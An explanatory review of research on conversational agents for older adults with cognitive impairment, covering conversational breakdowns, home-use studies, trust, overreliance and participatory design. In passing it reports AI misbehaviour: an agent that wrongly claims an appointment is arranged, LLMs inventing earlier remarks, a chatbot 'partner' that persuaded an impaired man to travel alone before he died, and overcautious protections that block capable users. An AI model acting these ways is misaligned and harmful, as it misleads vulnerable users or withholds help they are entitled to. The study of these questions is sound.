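People can repair a conversation only if the agent can act on their correction. In *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) examined 844 exchanges over 20 weeks between a scripted medication assistant and seven pairs of people, each made up of a person with MCI and a care partner. They counted any reply that didn't meet the person's expectations as a breakdown, and found 324, or 38 per cent of the exchanges, so this isn't a rate of mishearing.

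In 68 per cent of the breakdowns, people expected the assistant to remember something from an earlier conversation. In 43 per cent they wanted an explanation that it couldn't give, and in 39 per cent its wording caused the trouble. The last type, in which people departed from the script, made up 21 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because some exchanges had several problems. When one man answered a question about his pills with "Probably, let me go check with my wife", the assistant offered to set a reminder.

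To correct misunderstandings, people repeated themselves, used simpler words, reminded the assistant of earlier conversations or asked someone else in the house for help. Many of these attempts failed because the script had no way to handle the new information. A man with MCI complained that the assistant kept telling him to say things differently, "whatever that means", when he only wanted a yes or no. Like Billie's repeated question, that instruction didn't tell him what to change. Care partners often took over these corrections, which added to their work.

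The medication assistant also shows a limit of grounding, since the agent and the person can agree on something false. Billie's participants had cards with the right answers, but someone who says "I thought I already took it" may be wrong. If the agent accepts a mistaken correction, the person misses a dose, and if it rejects a correct one, the person may take the pill twice. When people said they couldn't remember, the assistant sensibly suggested looking in the pillbox, and people who are sure but mistaken need that advice too.

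### What changes with LLM agents

LLM agents should cope much better when people phrase things in their own way. An LLM that receives the right words is unlikely to turn bingo into "Game", and it can easily interpret "let me go check with my wife" as a request to wait. But an agent that can answer almost anything may also fail to check that it has understood. *Is That Clear?* cites research that found LLMs do far less grounding than people and tend to carry on as if they had already understood.

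If Ruth says "Move it to after lunch", for example, an LLM agent might move the wrong appointment to two o'clock and tell her that everything is arranged. That reply doesn't prompt her to check the new time.

A conversational agent has to distinguish a spoken correction from a new request. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a banking assistant. If someone says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40", the assistant should change the amount. If the person instead says "Also transfer 50 to Mary", it should start a second transfer. A health agent that confuses the two could book a second appointment when the person wanted to change the first.

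*ElderBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents that operate a phone follow the kinds of instructions older adults give. The agents had difficulty with instructions that left out information or contained hesitations and corrections. The paper recommends that agents ask for clarification before acting on an incomplete instruction.

AI-Care, the agent that Yadav and colleagues built for people with dementia, uses fixed rules to notice and correct misunderstandings. The rules list the details each task needs, and AI-Care asks for the next missing one. If a new answer contradicts an earlier one, it points out the conflict. If a request could refer to several calendar entries, it offers a numbered list. Afterwards it states in plain language what it has done. If someone changes the subject during a task, AI-Care saves the unfinished task and later asks whether to return to it, much as flexdiam does.

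AI-Care also treats medications and allergies as too important to settle by conversation. It keeps them in a separate record that care partners check, and neither the agent nor the person with dementia can change it by talking. As long as the record is right and up to date, this avoids the risk that the two agree on something false. It also takes some control away from the person, who may be the first to know that a doctor has changed a prescription.

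Yadav and colleagues planted no errors in their pilot, so it doesn't show whether the four women who took part would have noticed a wrong appointment. The team plans to compare how many errors people make and how much help they need when they do the same tasks by conversation and with the platform's ordinary menus.

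## What happens over weeks of use at home

In the laboratory, people used Billie or GRACE once or twice, usually with a researcher nearby. At home, people have to remember that the agent is there, and they can unplug it when it annoys them. Home studies are therefore much better evidence about continued use, but most measure how often people use the agent, which is hard to interpret.

### Smart speakers for people with MCI and their care partners

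Zubatiy and colleagues put a Google smart speaker in the homes of ten pairs, each a person with MCI and a care partner, for ten weeks. Two more ten-week rounds brought the total to 26 pairs. The researchers set no tasks because they wanted to see how people would use an ordinary commercial product. They logged 9,328 interactions, or about five per pair per day if every pair kept the speaker for the full ten weeks.

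The commands fell into three levels. Level 1 commands, such as asking about the weather, work without setup. Level 2 commands, such as setting a reminder or a calendar entry, involve personal details. Level 3 commands use an app from another company, such as a game. Both the people with MCI and their care partners mostly used level 1, for example for entertainment. When people with MCI benefited from level 2, their care partners had largely made it possible.

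Mathur and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, report that 86 per cent of the interactions in one of the group's earlier long-term studies concerned medication routines, including alarms and reminders. This is hard to reconcile with people using the speaker mostly for fun. The difference may come from how the logs count repeating alarms, since the researchers' definition of an interaction includes commands that take effect later. If every ring of a daily alarm counts, one request produces seventy entries in ten weeks, while a request for a song produces one. Most requests could then be for entertainment even though most logged interactions concerned medication. Neither paper confirms this.

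The speaker was hard to learn because commands had to fit a fixed pattern, which the person with MCI had to remember. Care partners tended to stop teaching and do the work themselves. Once they got a function working, they described relief at being able to rely on the speaker for some of the supervision.

When one partner operates the speaker for both, it is difficult to say who accepted what, since a husband may benefit from his wife's reminders for ten weeks without ever speaking to the device. Zubatiy and colleagues treat the pair as a single unit, which is a sensible way to find out whether the speaker helped the household but can't show whether the husband wanted it. This arrangement also makes the speaker depend on the person it is supposed to relieve, who is often old as well.

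Training may reduce some of the difficulty. *I can help with that* (Zubatiy, 2024), a doctoral thesis drawing on several home studies, found that cognitive status clearly affected how older people used commercial agents, and it suggests training as a way to get people to use them more thoroughly. A speaker that arrives in the post with no explanation may therefore do worse than the same speaker in a study where somebody explains it.

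### Three trade-offs

Zubatiy and colleagues describe the speaker's limitations as three trade-offs.

Fixed commands are quick when they work, but they are inflexible, and older people tended to talk to the speaker as they would to a person. Requests phrased that way failed, so people had to learn the commands.

There is a trade-off between an agent's proactivity (speaking first) and its user's autonomy. The speaker responded only after its owner spoke, so the owner had complete control but often got little out of it. This was partly because the researchers chose to use only the speaker's built-in functions.

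Personalisation competes with privacy. Participants wanted the speaker to remember earlier conversations and respond with some sympathy. The researchers told them not to reveal important personal details, because the details would go to Google. (The speaker kept no lasting memory of its users anyway, so a more talkative participant wouldn't have got a more personal service.)

*A Review of Challenges in Speech-based Conversational AI for Elderly Care* (2024) found privacy worries in six of ten studies. In one of the six, participants used the device less or abandoned it because of these worries. In another, some participants hadn't realised that the device could record, so a lack of complaints doesn't always mean that people are happy to be recorded.

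### A medication assistant that speaks first

MATCHA, the scripted medication assistant that often couldn't use people's corrections, ran on the touchscreen Google speaker that some of these pairs already had. In *A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults*, Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) explain that they avoided an ordinary alarm because someone who has forgotten taking a pill may take it again when told to. MATCHA instead asks, "Have you taken it yet?" and offers to check back later if the person says no.

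Seven pairs used it for four weeks. The people with MCI were aged 62 to 85 and took medication one to five times a day. The team then revised the assistant, and five of the pairs used the new version for another sixteen weeks.

| | First 4 weeks | Next 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 7 | 5 |
| Check-ins by the assistant | 476 | 1,120 |
| Check-ins answered | 84 (18%) | 760 (68%) |

The response rate rose from 18 to 68 per cent partly because two pairs left. One had five check-ins a day and found them tiresome, and the other was travelling for the summer. Going by the published medication schedules, these two pairs received 196 of the first 476 check-ins. Without them, the early response rate was 27 per cent, which implies that they answered only about eight check-ins between them. Their departure alone would have raised the average, but the five pairs who stayed also went from answering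 about a quarter of their check-ins to about two thirds.

The revisions probably contributed to the higher response rate. In the first version, a yes set off four seconds of loud cheering and four of clapping, which one man called "a little overwhelming". The team cut this to a two-second cheer. It also added touch buttons, gave people longer to answer, and fixed the assistant's habit of replying that it didn't understand when people said they were taking the pill now. The response rate jumped as soon as the new version arrived, which is easier to explain by a better design than by a slowly growing habit. But the first version stopped listening sooner and may have missed slow answers, which could account for some of the jump.

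Each pair used the buttons for 20 to 35 per cent of their responses. One woman with MCI said she went over and pressed a button when the speaker failed to catch what she said. "I don't know if it's my fault or hers", she said.

In a questionnaire after the first four weeks, participants rated the assistant's usability at about 85 out of 100, an excellent score. But the log showed that they had left more than four fifths of its questions unanswered during those weeks. A researcher with only one of these sources would have reported either a great success or something close to a failure, depending on the source.

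All five remaining pairs wanted to keep the assistant and had been using it for about 55 weeks when the paper was written. That is impressive for a reminder system, since people often tire of alarms. But the researchers chose the original seven pairs partly for their willingness and how much they already used the speaker, so the five who remained were the most committed of an already keen group.

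An answered check-in also doesn't prove that someone took their medication. The response rate depends on what people told the assistant, and one participant admitted that when their doctor asks about medication, "we have to say yes whether we did or not". The study suggests that check-ins might reduce double doses, but counting the pills left in the box would provide better evidence.

### The same conversations, counted as breakdowns

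The first paper counted all 844 exchanges, made up of the 84 and 760 answers, as engagement. Mathur and colleagues later found breakdowns in 38 per cent of them. In their reflection on this work, Zubatiy and colleagues describe these interactions as products of misalignment rather than successful exchange.

The assistant made 1,596 check-ins over the twenty weeks. If each exchange answered one check-in, people responded to 53 per cent of them, or 33 per cent when exchanges with a breakdown are excluded.

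Usage logs can overstate engagement because they count repeated attempts to be understood. If a user says she had her pill with her toast and the assistant doesn't understand, she may say it again more slowly, then finally just say yes. The log may then contain three exchanges where a better assistant would have needed one, making her look three times as engaged as someone who said yes the first time. Zubatiy and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and in the earlier speaker studies some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they had to repeat themselves.

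A reminder can still work when the conversation fails, so 38 per cent is not the assistant's failure rate. A man who answers a check-in with "why are you asking me now?" has heard the reminder, and he may go and look in the pillbox even if the assistant has no suitable reply.

Having to start from scratch each time bothered participants most in the interviews. The man with five check-ins a day said, "It's like talking to someone new every day". A daughter had asked for a daily follow-up an hour after each reminder, but got it only on the first day. One wife found the lack of memory disrespectful, because it suggested to her that the designers hadn't thought about the person who would be talking. These complaints take time to develop, because people who try an agent once for twenty minutes have no earlier conversation for it to remember.

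### Anne, an on-screen agent for people with dementia

Anne is an animated woman on a tablet who reads the news, gives medication reminders, keeps a calendar, and offers music, games and video calls. Users can speak to her or touch the screen. *Usability and Acceptance of the Embodied Conversational Agent Anne* (Stara et al., 2021) reports on 20 people with dementia who used her at home in Italy for four weeks, and on 14 family caregivers.

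The participants were 75.5 years old on average and had mild symptoms, scoring 24 to 27 out of 30 on a standard memory and thinking test. They still lived independently, and only six had used a tablet before. All participants received training, a printed manual and a telephone number for help. Five invited relatives declined to take part because caring already took too much of their time and effort, so the caregivers' results leave out some of the people under the most strain.

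Nobody withdrew. Participants rated Anne's usability at 67.1 out of 100 on average, just below the average of 68 for products in general, and caregivers rated it at 71.4. Stara and colleagues consider this encouraging for a prototype. The participants' scores varied a great deal (a standard deviation of 23.3), so some evidently found Anne easy to use and others found it very difficult.

The researchers tracked activity on the tablet and separated navigating menus from using a feature, such as opening a news story. The figures are adjusted for the number of people using Anne in each period.

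| Days | Navigation events | Events using a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 767 | 562 |
| 7–13 | 639 | 928 |
| 14–20 | 404 | 1,098 |
| 21–27 | 444 | 1,140 |

At first, participants took about 1.4 navigation steps for every feature they used, and by the last week only 0.4. Stara and colleagues conclude that people with mild dementia learned to handle the system. However, the software recorded another feature use each time someone started, quit or restarted a game, so replaying the same puzzle would lower the ratio even if the person had not become better at navigating.

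The number of users varied from period to period, even though nobody withdrew. If the figures in the table are averages per active user, the study's totals imply that 15 or 16 of the 20 participants were active in a typical week. Some people may have stayed in the study after they had mostly stopped using Anne.

Games accounted for 52,008 events, medication for 2,205 and news for 931. There were 55,442 touches and 853 successful voice interactions, but most of the touches came from games, which people played entirely by touch. Outside games, there were about 3,400 touches, so speech accounted for roughly a fifth of interactions, and for more than a third of those with the news. People used their voices when speaking suited the task, and might have done so more often if Anne had understood them better. "Sometimes Anne answers other questions", one participant complained, before wondering whether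 the problem was their own lack of technical skill.

An agent that talks but takes its answers by touch avoids this problem. Kopp and colleagues cite a 2013 randomised trial by Bickmore and colleagues of an automated exercise coach that spoke to older people, who replied on a touchscreen. The coach was effective in the short term. A randomised trial compares people who get the agent with people who don't, so unlike the other home studies, it can show whether the agent changes behaviour. But a short-term effect on exercise doesn't show that people will still want the coach a year later.

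The participants with dementia used Anne more over the four weeks, but their ratings for her usefulness fell significantly and their trust in her also declined. Questionnaires before and after the four weeks also showed that they became less anxious about her, enjoyed her more and felt more strongly that they were dealing with a social being. The caregivers' ratings for usefulness, trust, enjoyment and sociability all fell significantly.

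These results are compatible, because someone can enjoy a nightly puzzle on a device that doesn't help much with the calendar. The first questionnaire also mostly measured expectations, which normally fall once people use the real product. Still, anyone who judged Anne's usefulness by the rising activity would have been wrong.

The reminders mattered to some people. One participant, who had often taken medicine at the wrong time before, said, "I was very precise in my medicine intake thanks to Anna". Others said good morning to Anne or talked to her when they were lonely. Of the fourteen participants whose answers the paper classifies, six saw Anne as a friend, four saw her as an assistant or secretary, and four saw no particular role for her.

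### Billie at home for thirteen days

The home trial of Billie was much smaller. Kopp and colleagues planned it in three phases: interviews in people's flats with a full-size paper model, a short pilot with the working system, and a main study of about 15 days. When they published, one older woman had completed the main study.

She used Billie 61 times in 13 days, for 4 hours and 45 minutes in total. She used it two to eight times a day, averaging 5.3 in the first week and 4.2 over the last six days. Kopp and colleagues take this as a sign that she didn't lose interest. She was still using it every day, but the drop of about a fifth could equally be the start of a decline, and 13 days of data from one person aren't enough to tell.

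The researchers hadn't yet analysed the conversations, so they judged them roughly by length. They assumed the 33 interactions under two minutes, which averaged 45 seconds, were probably reminders. The other 28 averaged nearly nine minutes, and the longest took more than eighteen. By the end she had put 67 events in the calendar, including five recurring ones.

That comes to a little over four minutes of conversation for every event. Entering one on a paper calendar would take a few seconds. We can't tell from the total whether she enjoyed the company or spent much of the time getting Billie to understand her.

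Pilot participants, who had Billie for only three days, were more outspoken. One asked, "Who wants to have this in the living room?" and said they wouldn't buy it if it cost a lot. The objection to having it in the living room is partly about the research equipment, since the trial system included an eye tracker and recorded five channels of video. A commercial version could leave most of that out, but the price would still matter.

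Another complained that "He doesn't know anything about me" and thought it would take at least half a year to get used to such a device. The first complaint is similar to what the MATCHA users said about starting again every day, and a smaller screen wouldn't help. If this person is right about the half year, almost every home trial ends before people have formed a settled opinion.

Others liked Billie. One said that the two of them greeted each other kindly every morning. Another, who had been isolated in hospital after a coma, said they would have liked "such a guy next to my bed" to practise speaking with. Kopp and colleagues rightly call these remarks anecdotal.

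### What should count as success with an LLM agent

Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing Robin, their LLM agent, with older people who live on their own in flats within an assisted living community. The researchers no longer select people with MCI or study participants in pairs. Robin has a profile of each resident, including hobbies and preferences.

This changes all three trade-offs. Robin is flexible enough for people to speak in their own words, so the question is now whether they should have to ask at all. Robin speaks first, but residents control the schedule. The model runs on a university system that meets American health privacy rules, so the researchers no longer have to tell people not to share personal information. Zubatiy and colleagues also worry about the water and energy used to run a large model just to set a reminder.

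Better conversation also seems to raise people's standards. A retired English teacher discussed her book with Robin and said that it sounded like "a student who used SparkNotes", a set of study guides that students often use instead of reading the book. The old speaker couldn't have discussed the book at all, so nobody would have made that complaint about it.

The team started by counting interactions with Robin, as it had with the speakers, and soon ran into trouble. A resident who hears about the afternoon's concert and goes without replying produces no interaction at all. Some conversations now last more than five minutes and go back and forth dozens of times, and it isn't obvious whether one of those is worth more than a reminder. The problem affects most of what a log can show:

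| What the log shows | If things went well | If things went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Many commands in one day | The person enjoys music and quizzes | The person keeps repeating a failed request |
| No reply to a check-in | The person heard it and needed nothing else | The person was in another room |
| No commands from the person with MCI | The care partner's reminders are working | The person has given up |
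| A ten-minute conversation | The person likes talking | The person is trying to correct a mistake |

Zubatiy and colleagues recommend giving more weight to what people say than to how often they use the agent. They point out that their participants talked about relief, companionship, trust and independence, and never about interaction counts. The team now talks with participants every week instead of interviewing them once at the end of a study.

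Weekly interviews should help people who would struggle to remember ten weeks of use. But people are polite to researchers they see every week, perhaps more than to a stranger, and a regular visit may itself prompt them to use the agent. MATCHA's response rate rose slightly in the last weeks of the trial, when the researchers were getting in touch to arrange interviews.

Sound recordings could settle some of the ambiguous cases. For *Situated Understanding of Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), researchers put Amazon smart speakers and custom-built audio recorders in the homes of 15 older people, because logs and later interviews miss much of how people react to errors. With a recording, researchers can tell whether a silent user was satisfied or nobody was in the room, and whether an exchange was a chat or an argument. But a second listening device makes the privacy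 problem worse, and people who agree to one are probably not those who worry most about being overheard.

The right measure also depends on what the agent is for. A medication agent is meant to help people take the right pills, so a pill count would be more informative than a log or an interview. For a calendar like Billie's, researchers could check how many appointments people kept. For a companion, the person's own opinion matters most. In every case, researchers still need to ask whether the person wants the agent in the house, since a device can get someone to take every pill on time and still annoy them enough that they would rather not have it.

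## When people accept an agent that may be wrong

A person can like an agent, use it every day and follow advice that is wrong. Attitude, intention, use and continued use describe the person, so they don't measure whether the agent was right.

People usually notice when an ordinary tool fails, but someone with a poor memory may not notice when an agent is wrong. If Ruth asks an agent whether she has taken her morning tablet, she is asking because she can't remember. She therefore can't check the answer against her own memory, and a wrong answer will sound much like a right one.

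### Trusting too much and too little

Suppose the agent tells Ruth, "You took your blood-pressure tablet at eight." What happens next depends on whether that is true and whether she believes it. These are invented examples:

- **Justified trust:** A sensor in the pillbox recorded the dose correctly. Ruth knows about the sensor, sees that today's compartment is empty, and doesn't take another tablet.
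- **Excessive trust:** The agent has confused today with yesterday. Ruth believes it and misses a dose.
- **Refusal of correct advice:** The agent is right, but Ruth feels sure that she hasn't had the tablet and takes a second one.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper about people who use conversational agents to look up information, calls it overreliance when people accept wrong AI output and underreliance when they reject correct output. It cites research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

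To test whether people's trust in an agent is justified, researchers have to include bad advice as well as good, because someone who believes everything the agent says will also follow the good advice. The Bielefeld team did this by having Billie get appointments wrong on purpose.

The four women who tried AI-Care in its pilot gave it an average of 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Their trust may have been well placed, because AI-Care relies on checked records for allergies and should block a to-do item that conflicts with an allergy. But Yadav and colleagues didn't test whether the women would have trusted a less careful agent just as much if it had the same pleasant voice.

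### A symptom interview that patients liked

Breithaupt and colleagues' test of their interviewing agent allows a better comparison between what people thought of an agent and what it missed, because dementia specialists later interviewed most of the same people. The agent interviewed 30 adults with suspected Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, aged 72 on average. Eighteen brought an informant, usually a spouse or adult child. The specialists held their interviews up to three months later, without seeing the agent's findings.

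Nineteen people filled in a questionnaire about the agent, and most of their answers were positive. People valued its patience, which the researchers had built in by making it wait through five seconds of silence before speaking, or ten after a question that needed a longer answer. One person felt that it understood their information "more than most doctors".

To find out what the agent had missed, two readers marked each symptom in each transcript as present, absent, unclear or not discussed. Before settling their differences, the readers agreed substantially with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This figure does not measure agreement between the agent and the specialists. Where the two interviews conflicted, the readers used both transcripts to decide which was right.

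Across 25 pairs of interviews, the agent's transcripts showed 83.5 per cent of the symptoms that were clearly present (sensitivity) and none that were clearly absent (100 per cent specificity). Both figures are probably too high, because the readers relied partly on those transcripts to decide which symptoms were present, and they left unclear symptoms out of the calculation.

The researchers also compared two ways of instructing the language model, with 15 people each. In one, the model received the whole script at the start. In the other, it received one topic at a time and got the next when it produced the phrase "move on to next topic".

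| | One topic at a time | Whole script at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.6% | 78.7% |
| Important symptoms not discussed (median) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Length of interview (median) | 62 minutes | 39 minutes |

People were more satisfied with the version that covered one topic at a time. It asked one question per turn, followed up on vague answers and corrected more of its misunderstandings. The other version sometimes combined topics, for instance asking about empathy and then about scams before the person could answer.

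But the more natural version covered the topics less reliably. The interview got stuck if the model failed to produce the phrase, and skipped topics if the model produced it too often. The higher sensitivity doesn't make up for this, because the calculation seems to leave out symptoms that the agent never discussed. With so few interviews, the differences in the first two rows of the table could be due to chance. Still, satisfaction is a poor guide to completeness, because patients can't easily notice when the agent skips a topic.

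Specialists skipped more of the important symptoms than the agent did (a median of 30.4 per cent, compared with 13.0 per cent). But they spent about 25 minutes taking the history and may have left some questions out on purpose. The agent ended seven of the 30 interviews because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop.

Informants also held back. Some agreed with the patient's account even though they seemed to think otherwise, then gave the specialist conflicting information. Patients took nearly three turns for each informant turn with the agent, compared with about one and a half with the specialist. Breithaupt and colleagues attribute this to the patient's presence and plan to interview patients and informants separately by telephone.

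The patient's presence can't be the whole explanation, because patients and informants normally sat together for the specialist's interview too. Some informants told the researchers that they didn't want to upset their relative in an interview that wouldn't affect treatment, but felt they had to speak up in one that would. These informants might be franker with an agent whose report went to the doctor. Their frankness matters because patients don't always recognise their own symptoms. The researchers report that a patient can deny hallucinations in both interviews yet describe experiences that clearly are hallucinations.

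### The reasons people want from an agent

If an agent explains itself, people may be better able to judge when to believe it. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, asked 12 people with MCI and 11 of their partners, aged 65 to 78, what kind of explanation they would want. Participants looked at storyboards in which a household robot called Rosey gave a routine reminder or an emergency alert. Rosey then justified it in four ways. For a reminder to stretch, these were:

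- something the person had said, such as feeling sore the day before;
- sensor data, such as a watch showing more than an hour on the couch;
- an inference from the person's activity, such as not having moved around all morning;
- a confidence score ("I'm about 85% confident").

For reminders, explanations based on earlier conversations received the largest share of positive ratings. People found them warm and liked being remembered. For emergencies, people preferred sensor data and a direct tone. One man with MCI said he would be annoyed if Rosey was "too sweet to me when my kitchen may be on fire".

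Confidence scores did worst in both situations, although developers often hope they will help people decide how far to trust a system. Most of these participants trusted Rosey less when it gave a number without a reason, and the same man's wife said, "I want to know based on what".

In the later experiment with 140 older people, Mathur and colleagues also found that explanations based on sensor data were especially helpful in emergencies. The warm assistant earned more trust than the blunt one when both relied on the same evidence, so tone can evidently raise trust without making an agent more reliable.

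The explanation people liked best for reminders, which refers to something the user said earlier, may also be the hardest for someone with memory loss to check. Ruth can look in the kitchen if Rosey mentions smoke, but if it mentions something she said yesterday, she may not remember whether she said it. One participant thought this kind of explanation could jog the memory of someone with Alzheimer's ("oh yeah I did say that"). It could equally persuade them that they said something they never did, and an LLM can make up an earlier remark as fluently as it can recall a real one.

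The study can't show how often that would happen, because participants judged storyboards and the researchers didn't test whether they would notice a false explanation. Some participants worried about errors. A man with MCI whose watch often gave odd readings asked of Rosey, "Will she know when she's wrong?" He and his partner suggested that Rosey mention the watch's past problems and ask whether the person felt all right. That seems more useful than a percentage, because it tells people why they might doubt the alert and gives them something to check.

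Participants also wanted a short explanation first, with more detail if they asked for it. Some wanted to see the explanations given to their partner. One woman imagined an end-of-day summary of how often Rosey had reminded her husband to eat. She would worry less, but he might not want her to know.

### Five protections and the people who use them

In an interview study of 45 people with mild (22), moderate (12) or severe (11) impairment, Meng and colleagues identified five kinds of protection that designers had built into the participants' existing health tools to prevent excessive trust.

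| Protection | Example | What users found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI says | It lists possible causes of dizziness and suggests a doctor | It gives too little help with minor questions |
| Involving another person | A daughter reads the advice before her parent acts on it | Capable people need permission |
| Keeping the user thinking | It asks which drawer the medicine might be in | Repeated questions are tiring |
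| Limiting attachment | It ends a long chat and suggests doing something else | Talking to other people is less convenient |
| Explaining risks and settings | It warns that it is recording | The warning can be hard to understand |

A person could welcome one protection and resent another. The 67-year-old man who objected to needing his family's approval trusted a tool more because it wouldn't tell him what was causing his dizziness. A 65-year-old man liked this kind of caution less: "Sometimes I just want a general idea, not really to see a doctor."

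Together, the protections could also make tasks harder. A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people, and said that the accessibility features "themselves are big barriers". One woman stopped what she was doing when a warning told her to contact her family, although she didn't fully understand the message.

Meng and colleagues asked people about protections but didn't compare users with and without them, so the study can't show that asking a daughter prevents medication errors or that shorter chats preserve friendships.

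### Protection against autonomy

The first reason to protect users is that a wrong answer can harm them. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a cognitively impaired man of 76 who died in 2025 after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. People who can't tell that an answer is wrong can't sensibly choose to risk following it. Doctors in the study by Meng and colleagues added that someone should be accountable. One liked it when a tool said it wasn't sure, because patients might otherwise absorb wrong information.

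Fan and colleagues also tested ten language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 risky requests from imaginary older users, such as a request for instructions on repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark. Depending on the model, 10 to 77 per cent of answers were unsafe. When the researchers asked the models directly, most could identify at least 60 per cent of the requests as unsafe, so recognising a risk didn't guarantee a safe answer. A separate program that pointed out the risk beforehand raised one model's share of safe answers from 39.6 to 91.8 per cent.

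These figures depend on a strict definition of safety, which required an answer to avoid encouraging the danger and to mention the person's age-related vulnerability. Advice to switch on a lamp and get someone to hold the ladder would fail if it didn't mention age. Only 3 to 28 per cent of answers failed both requirements. A fit woman of 70 might find the "safe" answer patronising, and some of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed complained of similar treatment.

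The case for autonomy rests partly on the "dignity of risk", an idea Meng and colleagues cite. It holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. Protections can also put people off using a tool. One man said he just didn't want to use one that kept asking him questions. If people like him switch to an ordinary chatbot, they lose the protections altogether. Family approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since a daughter may know no more about drug interactions than her mother.

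Much of the dispute is about who decides whether a person can still make a particular choice. A diagnosis of mild impairment isn't enough to decide this, because someone may be able to choose when to exercise but not whether to double a dose. Meng and colleagues propose tools that adjust their protections as people's abilities change, using signs such as slow replies or expressions of frustration. But a person may reply slowly only because they were interrupted, and a tool that misread the delay could take choices away from someone capable of making them. Meng and colleagues also recommend that tools explain why a decision needs approval and let users say which decisions they want to keep.

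A simpler approach is to base the protection on the decision instead of the person. AI-Care partly does this. Users can change their calendar and to-do list by talking, but not their medication record. This seems a sensible compromise because a wrong calendar entry is usually easier to correct than a wrong dose. It doesn't work in every case, since a calendar entry may be for a hospital appointment.

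### What studies of LLM chatbots have measured

Trials could show whether these risks are common or rare, but researchers haven't yet used them to find out. Johnson, Duin and colleagues (2026), in *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models*, looked for studies in which people aged 60 or over used an LLM chatbot for their health, wellbeing or lifestyle. This is a living systematic review, so they plan to repeat the search and update the results after two years. The first search ran to May 2025 and found 2,065 records, from which nine studies qualified.

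The nine studies had 8 to 28 participants each, 135 in all. Most of the chatbots offered conversation or emotional support. Only one study involved people living with dementia, 20 residents of Canadian nursing homes who talked to a companion in virtual reality. Another tested a chatbot for people who care for someone with dementia.

The studies measured whether people could use the chatbots and liked them, and some also measured loneliness or depression. None tested whether a fully working chatbot improved care, and none reported safety outcomes, so we can't conclude that the chatbots caused no harm. Even if the researchers did look for harm, 135 people are too few to rule out rare problems. If a chatbot seriously misled one user in a hundred, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no case among 135 people.

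Johnson and colleagues rated each chatbot's technological readiness on a nine-point scale. The median was 7, which on their version of the scale means only that older people had tried the chatbot for its intended purpose in a suitable setting. No chatbot had reached level 8, which requires a trial of whether the chatbot works and is worth the cost.

Six of the nine studies used versions of GPT-3.5 and one used GPT-4. The interviewing agent, which wasn't in the review, ran on Claude 3.5. All of these are well behind current models. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, so the old results may exaggerate how often a chatbot is wrong today. But if mistakes become rarer and better worded, people will have less reason to check and may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. Fan and colleagues tested newer models on written requests, without older users, so they measured unsafe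 answers but not whether anyone would follow them.

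## How older and cognitively impaired people take part in design

In most of the studies described so far, people judged an agent that researchers had already designed. Participatory design lets future users influence the design while it can still change. The early work on Billie, the on-screen calendar assistant from Bielefeld, is a useful example because the researchers described their procedure step by step and mostly reported who had suggested what.

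### The four steps in Bielefeld

Henne, Kopp and Pitsch (2014), in *Virtuelle Assistenten als verbindende Schnittstelle zu verschiedenen Unterstützungssystemen*, describe the procedure as a cycle:

1. A focus group discusses a fictional user, which shows the researchers what participants need and what they think of technical assistants.
2. The researchers demonstrate the current prototype, and the group discusses it.
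3. Each participant uses the prototype for a simple task (in the first rounds, in a Wizard-of-Oz session), then rates it and answers questions. The computer logs the session and a camera films it.
4. The group meets again to discuss how the agent should develop.

The team uses the results to improve the software, then repeats the cycle to test the new version. Because the steps stay the same, the team can also compare older people with disabled people, and each version with the next.

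The order of the steps makes sense. A fictional user spares participants from discussing their own forgetfulness, although it also invites them to describe somebody else's needs. The demonstration shows people what is possible, which most of the older interviewees had not known. Using the prototype then brings up practical problems. For example, one older participant needed the volume turned up after Billie had introduced itself. By the last discussion, participants can talk about something they have used, and more of the older participants could by then imagine Billie helping them.

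### What participants asked for

Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues report that participants wanted Billie to speak first only to give a reminder that someone had set in advance. They wanted it to begin with a pleasant sound, then say the person's name, and try again later if the person didn't react. They also wanted the camera to switch on only once a conversation had started.

This sequence seems sensible for someone who is slow to shift attention, because Billie doesn't deliver the message until the person has had two chances to notice it. Participants also wanted large lettering and pictures on the calendar, more than one way to enter an appointment, and different intervals for reminders. Four of the six older people would have preferred Billie to look like a young adult of the opposite sex, and the other two liked the childlike figure.

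Older people suggested that the calendar show an overview of the month, while carers of the cognitively impaired users thought a single day would be more useful, with reminders just before each event. Both suggestions are plausible, since a month helps with planning and a single day gives someone who loses track of time less to search through. The prototype and the later version that Kopp and colleagues describe both showed a week, which neither group had suggested but which may be a reasonable compromise.

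A setting could easily give each user the calendar they prefer, but deciding what Billie should do when someone ignores it is harder. The participants wanted it to postpone the reminder. Henne, who worked for the care provider, and colleagues instead imagine an 86-year-old woman with mild dementia whose assistant contacts her every morning and alerts the home care service if she repeatedly fails to respond. A care service has good reason to want this alert, because she might have fallen. But it also uses the assistant to check on her, not just to remind her, and the focus groups' published wishes do not include such an alert.

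### Adapting the sessions to cognitive impairment

An ordinary design workshop is demanding because participants have to follow several speakers, understand abstract questions, imagine a product that doesn't exist, and remember what they thought of the first version while looking at the second.

The Bielefeld team avoided some of these difficulties for the adults with intellectual disability by using individual interviews, picture cards and the chart of faces.

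Some adaptations also help older people without cognitive impairment. *An Age‐Adapted Co‐Design Methodology for Community Health Research Involving Older Adults* describes workshops with older people who had type 2 diabetes. Some participants struggled with design terms such as "user journey mapping", and the researchers concluded that they also had to adapt the pictures and the length of the workshops.

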